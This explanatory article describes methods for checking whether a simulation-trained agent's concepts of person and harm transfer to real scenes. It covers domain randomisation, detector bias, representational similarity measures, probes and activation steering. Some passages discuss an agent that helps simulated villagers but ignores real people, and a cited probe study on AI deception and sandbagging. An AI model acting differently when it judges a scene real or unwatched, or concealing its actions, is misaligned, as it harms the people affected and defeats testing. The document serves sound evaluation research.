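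Image generators can also produce synthetic people. *PoseDreamer* (2026) used one to make more than 500,000 pictures of people with matching three-dimensional bodies. Training on these pictures made models more robust on everyday photographs, while training on rendered pictures made them more precise about body geometry. Training on both worked better than training on either alone. In a much smaller experiment, *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026) reports that a network learned human poses far less well from about 500 generated images than from 1,589 real ones, but learned them better from a mixture than from the real images alone. This is weak evidence because the experiment ran each condition only once and the image sets differed in size.

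The gap has therefore closed for some tasks, given large and varied data, but remains wide for others. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), still reports substantial losses when detectors move from synthetic to real images. It also notes that adding even a few real images often helps a lot. Real images may help by correcting shortcuts, which are features that identify a person only because of some quirk of the renderer. But real images would weaken a sealed agent's isolation, as would images from a generator trained on internet data.

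### Making reality look like one more variation

Domain randomisation, which the designers of the village could use without any real images, tries to prevent such shortcuts from forming. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to finding simple objects on a table:

1. They listed properties of the scene that should not change the answer, such as colour, lighting and camera position.
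2. For every training image, the simulator drew new values at random. Each surface got a plain colour, a blend of two colours or a checker pattern. The number and position of the lights changed, the camera moved and tilted slightly, and up to ten irrelevant objects appeared on the table.
3. The network predicted where the target object was, and training corrected its errors.
4. The researchers then tested the network on real webcam images without any further training.

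None of the simulated scenes looked realistic, but the network located objects in 480 webcam images to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. It usually did so even when it started from random weights and was trained on no real images. Its error in simulation was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so its error on real images was three to five times as large.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal account of why this works. Let $x$ stand for the relevant properties of a scene, $e$ for the irrelevant ones, $o(x,e)$ for the resulting image and $y$ for the correct answer. Training looks for a network $f$ that makes the average error as small as possible:

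$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y|x,e}\big[\ell\big(f(o(x,e)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random draws. If $y$ does not depend on $e$, a network that relies on $e$ will make mistakes whenever $e$ changes, so training pushes it towards answers that ignore $e$. For example, if every villager wore brown, a detector could use brown as a sign of a person. If the simulator dressed villagers in random colours and painted barrels and doors in the same colours, brown would no longer indicate a person, and the detector would have to use another sign, such as body shape. Differences between the clothes of real people and villagers would then matter less.

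Variety seems to matter more than realism or quantity. Fabbri and colleagues compared their dataset with an older one recorded in the same game with the same scripted scenes but less varied people. Greater variety in appearance alone raised average precision from 0.53 to 0.63 for YOLOv3 and from 0.70 to 0.79 for Faster R-CNN, though it barely helped CenterNet. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which adding variation helped more than adding realism.

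In the earlier BEDLAM dataset, some rendered people climbed stairs that were not there, because the researchers had used recordings of stair climbing without building any stairs. BEDLAM2.0 removed these scenes, along with scenes of people sitting on nothing. Models trained on BEDLAM2.0 alone were then less accurate on real people climbing stairs.

Properties that nobody varies in the simulation remain a problem. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height, so their network got no training on other heights. The people in BEDLAM2.0 include no children, no amputees and nobody with a cane or walker, and randomizing clothing does not add them. Hofmeijer and colleagues suspect that the gap between simulation and reality may never close completely, since some real variation is impossible to anticipate.

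The argument assumes that $e$ is irrelevant, and varying a feature that matters is also dangerous. Suppose the developers give villagers random skin colours, including grey and blue, to make the agent's concept of a person more general. This may work, but the agent will also learn that a grey face means nothing, when in a real person it can be a sign of shock. The randomisation could improve the agent's recognition of people and damage its recognition of harm, so developers would have to test the two separately.

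### Who the detectors miss

An average score can also hide failures on small groups. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people in the test images are lying on the ground, and a detector finds 95% of upright people but only 10% of those lying down. It finds 931 of the 980 upright people and 2 of the other 20, or 93.3% overall. A developer who saw only the total would have little reason to worry, even though the detector misses 90% of people lying on the ground, the village agent's main test case.

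Researchers have measured differences of this kind, mostly in detectors that learned from real photographs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled pedestrians by age and gender, and in some cases skin tone. On average, the detectors missed a 20.14% higher proportion of children than of adults. The researchers labelled only pedestrians who were reasonably large in the image and barely hidden, so distant or obscured children do not explain the result, although children's smaller size might explain some of it. Overall differences by gender and skin tone were small, but the detectors missed women more often than men at night. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites earlier studies that found more misses among darker-skinned pedestrians, so the evidence on skin tone is mixed.

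Detection also depends on posture. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Misses were more common among people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side, who are often crossing in front of the car. Hidden legs raised the miss rate more than a hidden head did. When only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 counted, the best detector's miss rate was about 9 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden than for those whose left ankle was visible. For another detector, ALFNet, the difference was about 32 points. The study did not separate out people lying in the road, who would be rarer and probably harder to detect.

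Training on rendered people can help models detect wheelchair users in photographs. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *WheelPose*, show an existing pose model placing a man's shin on the wheel of his chair and failing to detect a wheelchair dancer. They attribute these errors to training data, citing a survey of 704 public datasets of human movement that found none showing people with disabilities playing sport, performing artistically or doing everyday tasks. They rendered tens of thousands of images of synthetic wheelchair users and fine-tuned existing models on them, which improved both detection and pose estimation on real wheelchair users. But their synthetic people all have four limbs, so this training set also lacks amputees.

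Darkness is easier to vary, but developers have to simulate the camera's noise as well as the lower light. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) describes a test in which researchers darkened well-lit photographs of people to match photographs taken in low light, then ran a detector on both. When they used a physical model of the camera's noise, the detector did about equally well on the two sets. Dimming alone gave a worse match. A simulated village in which night is only a darker version of day could therefore mislead developers about how the agent will see at night.

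The developers could run similar checks on the village agent using existing photographs, and could run far more of them than staged accidents. They would need enough pictures of children, wheelchair users, people on the ground and people in the dark to report misses separately for each group. The agent might do better or worse than the detectors, because they were given the correct box for every person during training, while the agent would have had to form its concept of a person without such labels.

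### Detecting a person without caring

A person detector finds people but does not assign them any value. The same output can be used to control a car's brakes or a weapon. In Byrnes's terms, a detector does part of the world model's job and has no assessor. Success on photographs would therefore rule out only one explanation for why an agent ignores injured people, which is that it cannot see them.

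A person detector is still useful when a behavioural test goes wrong. Suppose the agent walks past an actor lying in the road, and the developers replay its camera images through its network. If the detector finds no sign that the network registered a person, they should work on the agent's vision, perhaps by adding more varied villagers lying on the ground to the simulation. If the network clearly registered the actor, more varied villagers are unlikely to help. The developers would then have to find out whether the agent saw him as injured, perhaps with a probe for harm, and whether it took the scene to be real.

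## Comparing internal representations of simulated and real inputs

A detector or probe tests for one concept, which developers must choose in advance. Similarity measures compare all the activity in a layer of the network, so they are useful before developers know where the network represents the concepts of person and harm. For the village agent, developers would record the network's activity on simulated scenes and on their real counterparts, then calculate how similar the two sets of recordings are.

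### Representational similarity analysis

The standard method comes from neuroscience. Researchers wanted to compare brains with each other and with computer models, but they did not know which neuron in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another, or to which unit in a model. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns within each brain or model instead. If a cat and a dog produce similar activity within each of two brains, and a car produces quite different activity, then the two brains organise these objects in the same way, regardless of which neurons are active.

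Applied to the village agent, representational similarity analysis (RSA) has four steps:

1. The developers choose a set of scenes and prepare each one in both domains, such as a simulated man lying beside a cart and a photograph of a real man lying beside a similar cart.
2. They show every scene to the agent and record the activity of one layer. If the layer has 1,000 units, each recording is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions.
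3. For the simulated scenes, they measure the distance between every pair of points and enter the results in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. They build a separate matrix for the real scenes.
4. They correlate the two matrices, entry by entry.

If $x_i$ is the activity for the simulated version of scene $i$, and $y_i$ is the activity for the real version, the score is

$$\text{RSA} = \underset{i<j}{\text{corr}}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big)$$

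The correlation is calculated over all pairs of scenes, so 20 scenes give 190 pairs. A score near 1 means that scenes close together in the agent's recordings from simulated inputs are also close together in its recordings from real inputs.

Distance in step 3 can be measured in several ways. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains a popular one, 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which disregards the overall level of activity. This would be a poor choice for testing a value, because an agent might respond to real injuries with the right pattern at 40% of the usual strength, too weak to trigger any action, and the measure would miss it. To check that a score is not due to chance, researchers shuffle the scene labels many times and recalculate the score each time. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the distances are not independent,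 since each of the 20 scenes contributes to 19 of them.

A single matrix can also show how a representation groups its inputs. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe recordings from areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. In the middle areas, different faces seen from the same angle produced similar activity, while in an area further forward, the same face produced similar activity from different angles. The village agent's developers could put the simulated and real scenes into one matrix to see whether a layer groups them by injury or by domain.

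Comparing representations of simulated and real inputs requires scenes with matching content. *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity* (2024), which concerns models that estimate a person's pulse from video, warns that comparing one model's activity on two different datasets may pick up incidental differences between them. If the simulated scenes showed farmers and the real ones showed office workers, a low similarity score could be due to the different settings rather than to one set being simulated.

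### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers often use a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. It starts from similarities between scenes instead of distances. Let $X$ be a table with one row of activity for each of $n$ simulated scenes, and $Y$ the same for the real scenes. Then $K = XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every pair of simulated recordings, and $L = YY^{\top}$ does the same for the real ones. The score is

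$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ subtracts the average recording in each domain. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when scenes that are similar in one domain are also similar in the other. Dividing by the square root scales the result to between 0 and 1.

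The CKA score stays the same if someone rotates all the points in one table or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because two networks can learn the same thing in rotated forms, with later layers that suit each form. They did not want the score to ignore every reversible linear change, because it then couldn't tell representations apart once there were at least as many units as scenes. CKA matched the corresponding layers of networks that started from different random weights, where earlier measures had failed.

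The village agent, however, is one network with one set of weights, so its later layers do not adjust if real scenes produce activity that is rotated, weaker or shifted.

### A perfect score from an agent that never reacts

Suppose a layer has only two units, one for harm and one for person. An injured villager produces the activity (1, 1), a safe villager (0, 1) and an intact crate (0, 0). A readout, such as one of Byrnes's thought assessors, that fires when the harm unit exceeds 0.5 will fire only for the injured villager.

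Now suppose that real scenes produce the same three points shifted by (−0.8, 0). The real injured person is at (0.2, 1), the safe person at (−0.8, 1) and the crate at (−0.8, 0). The shift leaves the distances between the points unchanged, so RSA gives a perfect correlation of 1. CKA is also 1, because its centring step removes mean offsets, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes. Yet harm is only 0.2 for the real injured person, so the readout never fires.

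RSA's result is accurate for what it measures. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full distance matrix captures what information is available to any linear decoder. A new readout with its threshold at −0.3 would identify the real injured person without error, but the agent still has its old readout, with the threshold at 0.5.

Wasserstein distance would detect the shift, because it compares the positions of the points directly. It is the smallest average distance that someone would have to move the simulated points to turn them into the real ones. For two sets of $n$ points,

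$$W = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i - y_{\pi(i)}\rVert$$

where $\pi$ is a way of pairing the points off. In the example, every point has to move 0.8, so $W = 0.8$. But the minimum allows any pairing, so Wasserstein distance has a blind spot of its own, which the last row of this table shows.

| Change in the real points | RSA | CKA | Wasserstein distance | Readout on real scenes |
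|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by (−0.8, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | Never fires |
| Shrunk to 40% | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | Never fires |
| Injured and safe person swapped | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Fires only for the safe person |

After the swap, the agent reacts to safe people and ignores injured ones. The Wasserstein distance is still 0, because the two sets contain the same three points. RSA detects the problem, while CKA gives 0.7, which a developer might take for reasonable agreement.

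The developers can do better by measuring the distance between each real scene and its own simulated counterpart, $\lVert x_i - y_i\rVert$. They can do this because the units are the same in both domains, whereas neuroscientists comparing two different brains can't. The distance is 0.8 for every scene after the shift, and 1, 1 and 0 after the swap. It still doesn't show whether the difference affects the harm readout, since a shift of 0.8 along the person unit would leave that readout unchanged.

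If the developers know which readout makes the agent help, they should record its output on the real scenes and look at the values themselves. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) covers a newer, task-focused measure based on the decision variable, the number a readout compares with its threshold. In the shifted example, the harm values are 1, 0 and 0 in simulation and 0.2, −0.8 and −0.8 in reality. A simple correlation would miss the failure again because the two sets of values are perfectly correlated. Similarity measures are more useful when nobody has found the readout, or when the developers want to find the layer where the representations of real and simulated scenes begin to diverge.

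### Robots trained on simulated and real data

The best evidence on whether similar representations go with better performance comes from experiments with robot arms. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies, the networks that turn camera images into movements, on data from two domains. For each of three tasks (fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away), they had 50 human demonstrations from the target domain and about 3,000 generated runs from a simulator. They varied the weight of the target data in training from 0 to 100%.

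The target domain was a real robot in some experiments and a second simulator in others. The second simulator let the researchers control the gap between domains by changing the scene's appearance, its physics, or both. They took 1,024 samples from each domain and measured the Wasserstein distance between the network's representations of the two sets. They also counted how often each policy succeeded, over 200 trials in simulation or 30 on the real robot.

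Policies with better-aligned representations generally did better. The correlation between alignment and success was about 0.6 to 0.8 in every setting except one, though one of the two correlation measures was sometimes closer to 0.4. In the exception, where only physics differed, the correlation could be negative, meaning that policies with better-aligned representations did worse.

To test whether alignment causes success, the researchers added a training penalty that pushed the representations of simulated and real inputs apart. Success fell in all three tasks, from an average of 0.52 to 0.47. This supports a causal role for alignment, but the effect is small, and the penalty might have harmed the policy in other ways.

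The researchers also trained a small classifier to tell from the policy's representation which domain an input came from. Although the representations were close together, the classifier was right almost 100% of the time in every setting, including those where points from the two domains seemed to overlap in a two-dimensional plot.

These results are partly encouraging for the village agent because they show that a network can represent simulated and real scenes in similar ways without being explicitly trained to do so. But the robots learned from real demonstrations, which the village agent would not have. Lei and colleagues also normalised the representations within each domain before measuring the distance between them. If this included subtracting each domain's average, as normalisation often does, it would have hidden a shift like the one in the example above. The robots' tasks, which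 involved handling nuts and mugs, also did not test concern for people.

### Why some separation helps

A robot needs to distinguish the domains because the right movement can differ between them. Suppose a real mug is heavier than its simulated copy and needs a firmer grip. Lei and colleagues show how this affects the kind of policy they studied, which starts from a random movement and refines it in steps. At each step, the policy gives the real examples a weight of

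$$\hat{w}_{\text{real}} = \frac{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z)}{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{sim}}(a,z)}$$

and the simulated examples the rest. Here $z$ is the representation of the current scene, $a$ is the partly refined movement, and $w$ is the weight of real data in training. Each $p$ measures how closely the training examples from that domain match both $a$ and $z$.

If the two domains are far apart, $p_{\text{sim}}$ is close to 0 whenever the robot sees a real mug, so the real examples get nearly all the weight and the robot gains almost nothing from 3,000 simulated runs. If the domains overlap completely and the examples match equally well, the real examples get weight $w$. With $w = 0.1$, the simulated examples would get 90% of the weight, and the robot would often grip the real mug too loosely. Partial overlap works best, because the simulated examples are close enough to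 guide the movement while the real ones still determine the final action.

This would explain the negative relation when only physics differed. The two domains looked alike, so the policy had trouble telling them apart, and bringing their representations closer made it harder to choose different movements for each. Lei and colleagues also varied how strongly training aligned the two domains' representations. Success rose with alignment up to a point, then fell once the domains became hard to distinguish.

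Their most successful method gave the policy a label for each input's domain and trained the rest of the representation to be similar across domains. On the real robot, with the best data mixture for each task, it succeeded in an average of 21 out of 30 trials, compared with about 15 for ordinary training on mixed data.

Representing whether a scene is simulated or real creates a risk for values, because an agent that can use this information to choose a firmer grip can also use it to decide whether to help. Suppose the village agent's layer has a third unit, which is 0 for simulated scenes and 1 for real ones. An injured villager is at (1, 1, 0) and a real injured person is at (1, 1, 1). The harm readout fires for both. One agent ignores the third unit and helps both. Another helps only when the third unit is below 0.5, so it helps the villager but not the real person.

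Both agents score 1 on RSA and CKA and have a Wasserstein distance of 1, which is larger than the 0.8 for the agent whose harm readout never fired. No measure of this layer can distinguish them, because their recordings are identical and they differ in how later parts of the network use them. Even perfect alignment therefore doesn't rule out a gated value. To find one, the developers would have to change what the agent takes the scene to be and see whether its actions change.

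They could instead try to remove information about the domain from the representation, so that a gate would have nothing to depend on. But the robot results suggest that this would also make the agent less competent. A real person may be heavier and more fragile than a villager, and an agent that cannot tell the difference might injure someone while lifting them.

### Confounded scenes, outliers and small samples

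A high RSA score can come from something other than the concept the developers care about. Suppose every injured person in the test scenes is bleeding, in both domains. A layer that represented only the amount of red in the image would score highly, because the distances between scenes would be similar in simulation and in reality. Developers can avoid this surface match by varying the cues separately, as in a behavioural test.

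Visual similarity between scenes can also raise the score. Paired scenes share a layout, so two scenes that look alike in simulation will often look alike in reality, and even an untrained network would preserve some of this similarity. To correct for this, developers can measure the distances between the raw images, use regression to remove their contribution from both matrices, and correlate what remains.

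Low similarity scores can also mislead. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that represent compass direction. Each neuron responds to half of all directions and most strongly to one. If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each of these directions activates a single neuron, and the similarity between north and east is 0. If all four preferences rotate by 45 degrees, each of these directions activates two neurons. North and east then share one neuron, and their similarity rises to 0.5. With weights adjusted for each case, a readout can recover the direction perfectly in both.

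Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also prove a general result that is more relevant to the village agent, whose readout stays fixed. If all directions are equally common and the right answer does not depend on direction, the same readout works equally well before and after the turn. Whether a man is injured does not depend on which way he is lying, so such a change could lower the similarity score without affecting the agent's ability to recognise his injury. They write that sensitivity to these changes can be "either a bug or a feature" depending on the purpose, so they do not dismiss the measure. They also warn that the choice of test stimuli can hide or exaggerate the effect, which is a reason to show the agent people lying in many positions.

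*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) explains that CKA is also sensitive to outliers. Suppose the developers take the example in which the injured and safe person swap places and add a fourth scene, a market fire with many casualties, which produces the activity (10, 10) in both domains. CKA rises from 0.7 to 0.99, and the RSA correlation rises from −0.5 to above 0.99, although the agent still confuses injured and safe people. Both scores now depend mainly on the large gap between the fire and the other scenes. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, reduces the problem but still gives about 0.81. Recalculating the score with each scene left out in turn would be safer.

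Conversely, Davari and colleagues found that in many cases they could easily change a network's CKA score without substantially changing what the network did. Neither a high score nor a low one is therefore enough to predict behaviour.

Using too few scenes can inflate CKA. When a layer has far more units than there are scenes, the recordings of different scenes are nearly at right angles to each other in both domains, whatever they represent. With 20 scenes and 1,000 units of random, unrelated activity, the expected CKA is about 0.98. The usual remedy is an unbiased version of CKA that leaves out each scene's similarity to itself. RSA largely avoids this error because it compares only pairs of different scenes. Someone testing the village agent with a few dozen staged accidents would need unbiased CKA or RSA, along with a control that shuffles the scenes.

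### Comparing situations by their consequences

A newer approach judges two situations by what happens next instead of by how the network currently represents them. Researchers call two states bisimilar if the same actions lead to the same rewards and to equivalent later states. Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, apply this idea across domains. They build on a metric that defines the distance between a simulated state $s_1$ and a real state $s_2$ as

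$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a\Big\{\big|R_{\text{sim}}(s_1,a) - R_{\text{real}}(s_2,a)\big| + \gamma\,W_1\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot|s_1,a),\,P_{\text{real}}(\cdot|s_2,a);\,d\big)\Big\}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for action $a$, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of the future. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, measured with $d$ itself. Suppose helping earns a reward of 1 in simulation and 0.9 in reality, the distributions of next states are 0.5 apart, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The distance for that action is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and $d$ is the largest of these distances over all actions. The best total rewards the agent can get from the two states differ by at most $d$.

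This distance would reflect the shift in the earlier example. If the real injured person and the injured villager need the same help and benefit from it equally, a representation should place them close together, and one that puts one at 0.2 on harm and the other at 1 is wrong.

Deng and Hanna train a network using an approximation of the metric. They record real runs, replay the same actions in a simulator, and teach the network to give matching moments similar representations when they lead to similar outcomes. They then train a policy in simulation on those representations and run it on the real robot without further training. With this method, a real arm pushed a T-shaped block into position in 50% of trials, compared with 42% for the best alternative and 18% for a policy taken straight from simulation. Each method had only three training runs, so the lead over the best alternative is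 uncertain. The advantage was clearer in transfer between two simulators, where a robot with a forward-facing camera found its goal 50% of the time, compared with 37% for the best alternative.

Deng and Hanna also tried a simpler version that aligned only the averages of the predicted next states. It did well in simulation but worst after transfer, scoring 0.126 against 0.251 for the full method. They attribute this to the spread of the predictions, which the simpler version did not constrain and in which the network could still encode the domain. If so, the two domains remained separate even though their averages looked aligned.

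The method would be hard to use on the village agent because it needs real recordings with rewards attached. The developers would have to collect recordings of real accidents and score how well each response turned out. Training on those scores would also teach the agent new values from real data, so the result would no longer test what it learned in the village. Deng and Hanna point out that the method also has trouble when outcomes differ abruptly between simulation and reality. A real gripper may close on an object while the simulated one slips, yet training still makes the two representations more alike. Similarly, a real patient might die after treatment that always revives a villager, and the agent would learn to represent the two cases as the same.

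## Probes: reading the concepts of harm and person from internal activity

To test whether the village agent's representation of harm carries over to real people, its developers can train a probe for that concept. They show the agent several hundred scenes, some with an injured villager and some without, and record the activity of one layer. Without changing the agent's network, they then train a small classifier to tell from the recordings alone whether a scene contains an injured villager.

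The simplest kind is a linear probe, which adds up the activity of all the units with a different weight for each:

$$s = w^{\top}z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activity levels, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until scenes with an injury tend to score above 0 and the others below it. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the score measures how far a scene's activity lies along that direction. In the two-unit layer used earlier, an injured villager produced the activity (1, 1) and a safe one (0, 1). A probe with $w = (4, 0)$ and $b = -2$ gives them scores of 2 and −2.

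Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful scenes score 2.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, −0.3 and −1.1. The harmful scene scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless scene, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result well below that means the probe tends to rank harmless cases above harmful ones.

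AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a probe fails seriously. In the earlier example of a shift, a real injured person produced (0.2, 1) and a real safe person (−0.8, 1). The same probe scores them −1.2 and −5.2. The injured person scores higher, so the AUROC is 1, but neither score is above the threshold of 0, so the probe would miss every real injury. The developers should therefore also report how many real injuries the probe detects at a threshold they chose in simulation.

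### Training in one domain and testing in the other

The cross-domain protocol uses two probes:

1. The developers train a probe on labelled simulated scenes and check that it works on simulated scenes it has not seen.
2. They run the same probe, with the same threshold, on labelled real cases.
3. They train a second probe on some of the real cases and test it on the rest.

| First probe (trained on simulated cases), tested on real ones | Second probe (trained on real cases), tested on real ones | Likely explanation |
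|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The network encodes harm in much the same way in both domains |
| Fails | Succeeds | The information is present but encoded differently |
| Fails | Fails | The information is absent, or a linear probe cannot read it |
| Succeeds | Fails | There were too few real cases to train the second probe |

The shifted example belongs in the second row if the developers judge the first probe by its threshold. The second probe lets the developers read the concept in real scenes, but the agent's own readout, like the first probe, learned from simulated scenes, so it may fail for the same reason.

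Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, applied this protocol to deception in a language model. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. It did fairly well on one, with an AUROC of 0.874, but scored only 0.706 on a dataset in which an AI trader conceals insider trading in a report, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained on those last two datasets scored 0.936 and 0.869. So the model's activity did distinguish honest from deceptive answers in both, but the first probe had learned a direction that did not carry over to them.

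A second probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the real cases are staged accidents, the probe might learn to recognise overacting. One check is to run it on the simulated scenes, where nobody overacts. Also, if the layer has 1,000 units and there are only 40 photographs, some set of weights will nearly always separate the photographs perfectly, whatever their labels, so the developers have to test the probe on photographs they did not use in training.

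Even if both probes fail, the developers can't conclude that the network has no concept of harm. Suppose exactly one of two units is active when someone is injured, and both or neither are active otherwise. Together the two units determine whether someone is injured, but no weighted sum of them separates the cases. A more complex probe could recover this information, though a sufficiently complex probe might also compute the answer from raw information about the scene.

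### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success is its own work. They studied probes that read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For a control task, they gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives their measure as

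$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For the village agent, the developers could give each villager a random label, A or B, and train a probe to predict it. Suppose a linear probe gets 95% on injuries and 60% on the random labels, while a larger probe gets 97% and 92%. The larger probe's selectivity is 5 points, compared with 35 for the linear probe, so its accuracy on injuries is weaker evidence that the agent represents injury. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech.

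*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control, which can make the control much easier than the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on a control task even though other tests suggested the probe itself was learning little. The network may have represented which word it was reading, which makes random labels easier to learn. The village agent surely represents which villager it is looking at, so a high control score would not prove that a probe for injuries was useless. Control tasks are best for comparing probes on the same layer.

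### A concept the network represents but does not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available in the network. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that such information can have little effect on action. They tested robot policies that take a camera image and a written instruction. In a familiar scene, they changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could also see and reach. π0.5 went for the new object in 10.8% of real trials and the old one in 80.8%. GR00T N1.7 went for the new object in 4.2% and the old one in 94.2%.

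Linear probes could still read the newly requested object from both policies with almost perfect accuracy. The robots had probably learned during training that each scene went with one task, and they kept doing that task.

The probes' task was easy, however, because they read the activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, where information about the named object was bound to be plentiful. A probe closer to the robot's choice of action might have produced a different result. The developers of the village agent should therefore probe several parts of its network to find where the concept stops having an effect.

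### Erasing and adding a direction

Researchers can test whether a network uses a represented concept by changing the representation and watching what the network does. If $h$ is the activity of a layer and $v$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the two standard changes are

$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v \qquad\qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha v$$

The first removes the part of the activity that lies along the direction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses this on robot policies to check the results of probes. The second shifts the activity along the direction by an amount $\alpha$, as *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) does with moral concepts.

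In the two-unit layer, the direction for harm is (1, 0). Erasing it changes the activity for an injured villager from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which is the activity for a safe villager. An agent that relies on this representation should then walk on. If it still helps, it is using something else, perhaps a second copy of the information in another layer. For the real injured person at (0.2, 1), adding 0.5 along the harm direction gives (0.7, 1), which is above the readout's threshold of 0.5. If the agent now helps, the rest of its network works and the real scene was activating the representation too weakly.

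A large enough change in any direction to a network's internal activity may alter its behaviour. The developers therefore need to try random directions of the same length, and to check that changing activity along the harm direction does not affect unrelated behaviour, such as how the agent steers its cart.

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) combined a probe with this kind of intervention to study intent to harm. They gave Gemma 4 12B, a language model, a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The doctor then either keeps quiet or reports it. The model rated how much the doctor had acted from each of several motives, using a six-point scale. On average, it rated intent to harm 0.70 points lower than people did.

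A low rating for intent to harm could mean that the model represented little such intent, or that it represented the intent but left it out of its answer. To distinguish these possibilities, Wu and Shi trained a probe on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that gave the person a different motive. They applied the probe just before the model answered and put its reading and the model's rating on the same scale, where 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive and 1 is the level for texts that state an intent to harm. When the doctor reported the fraud to the authorities, the probe read 0.16 and the rating corresponded to 0.01, a difference within the margin of error. A sentence saying that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague raised the probe's reading to between 0.90 and 1.01. The probe could therefore detect the intent when the text stated it, and it found no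 sign of a strong hidden intent when the text did not.

Wu and Shi then took the average activity for texts stating an intent to harm, subtracted the average for texts stating the opposite motive, and added 0.88 times the difference to the model's activity. This raised the rating for intent to harm to the human level. In an earlier version of the experiment, adding random vectors of the same length ruined the model's output, so an arbitrary change of that size does not have the same effect.

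This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgements, but the effect was not specific to harm. The same push raised the ratings for self-interest almost to the human level, but it also raised the ratings for concern for others, which were already too high. In addition, the model was judging someone else's motives in a story and had no opportunity to prevent harm.

Directions in a model's internal activity often seem to be less specific than their labels. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 14 language models in which adding one evaluative direction shifted both moral and purely descriptive judgements. A direction that the village agent's developers labelled "harm to a person" might similarly represent anything bad, including a broken cart. They could test this by adding scenes with damaged objects and no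 injured people. Erasing a direction can look more specific than adding one. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), removing the direction for one moral theme did the most damage to text about that theme. The researchers call this result preliminary because they did not compare it with removing random directions.

### Synthetic text in place of simulation

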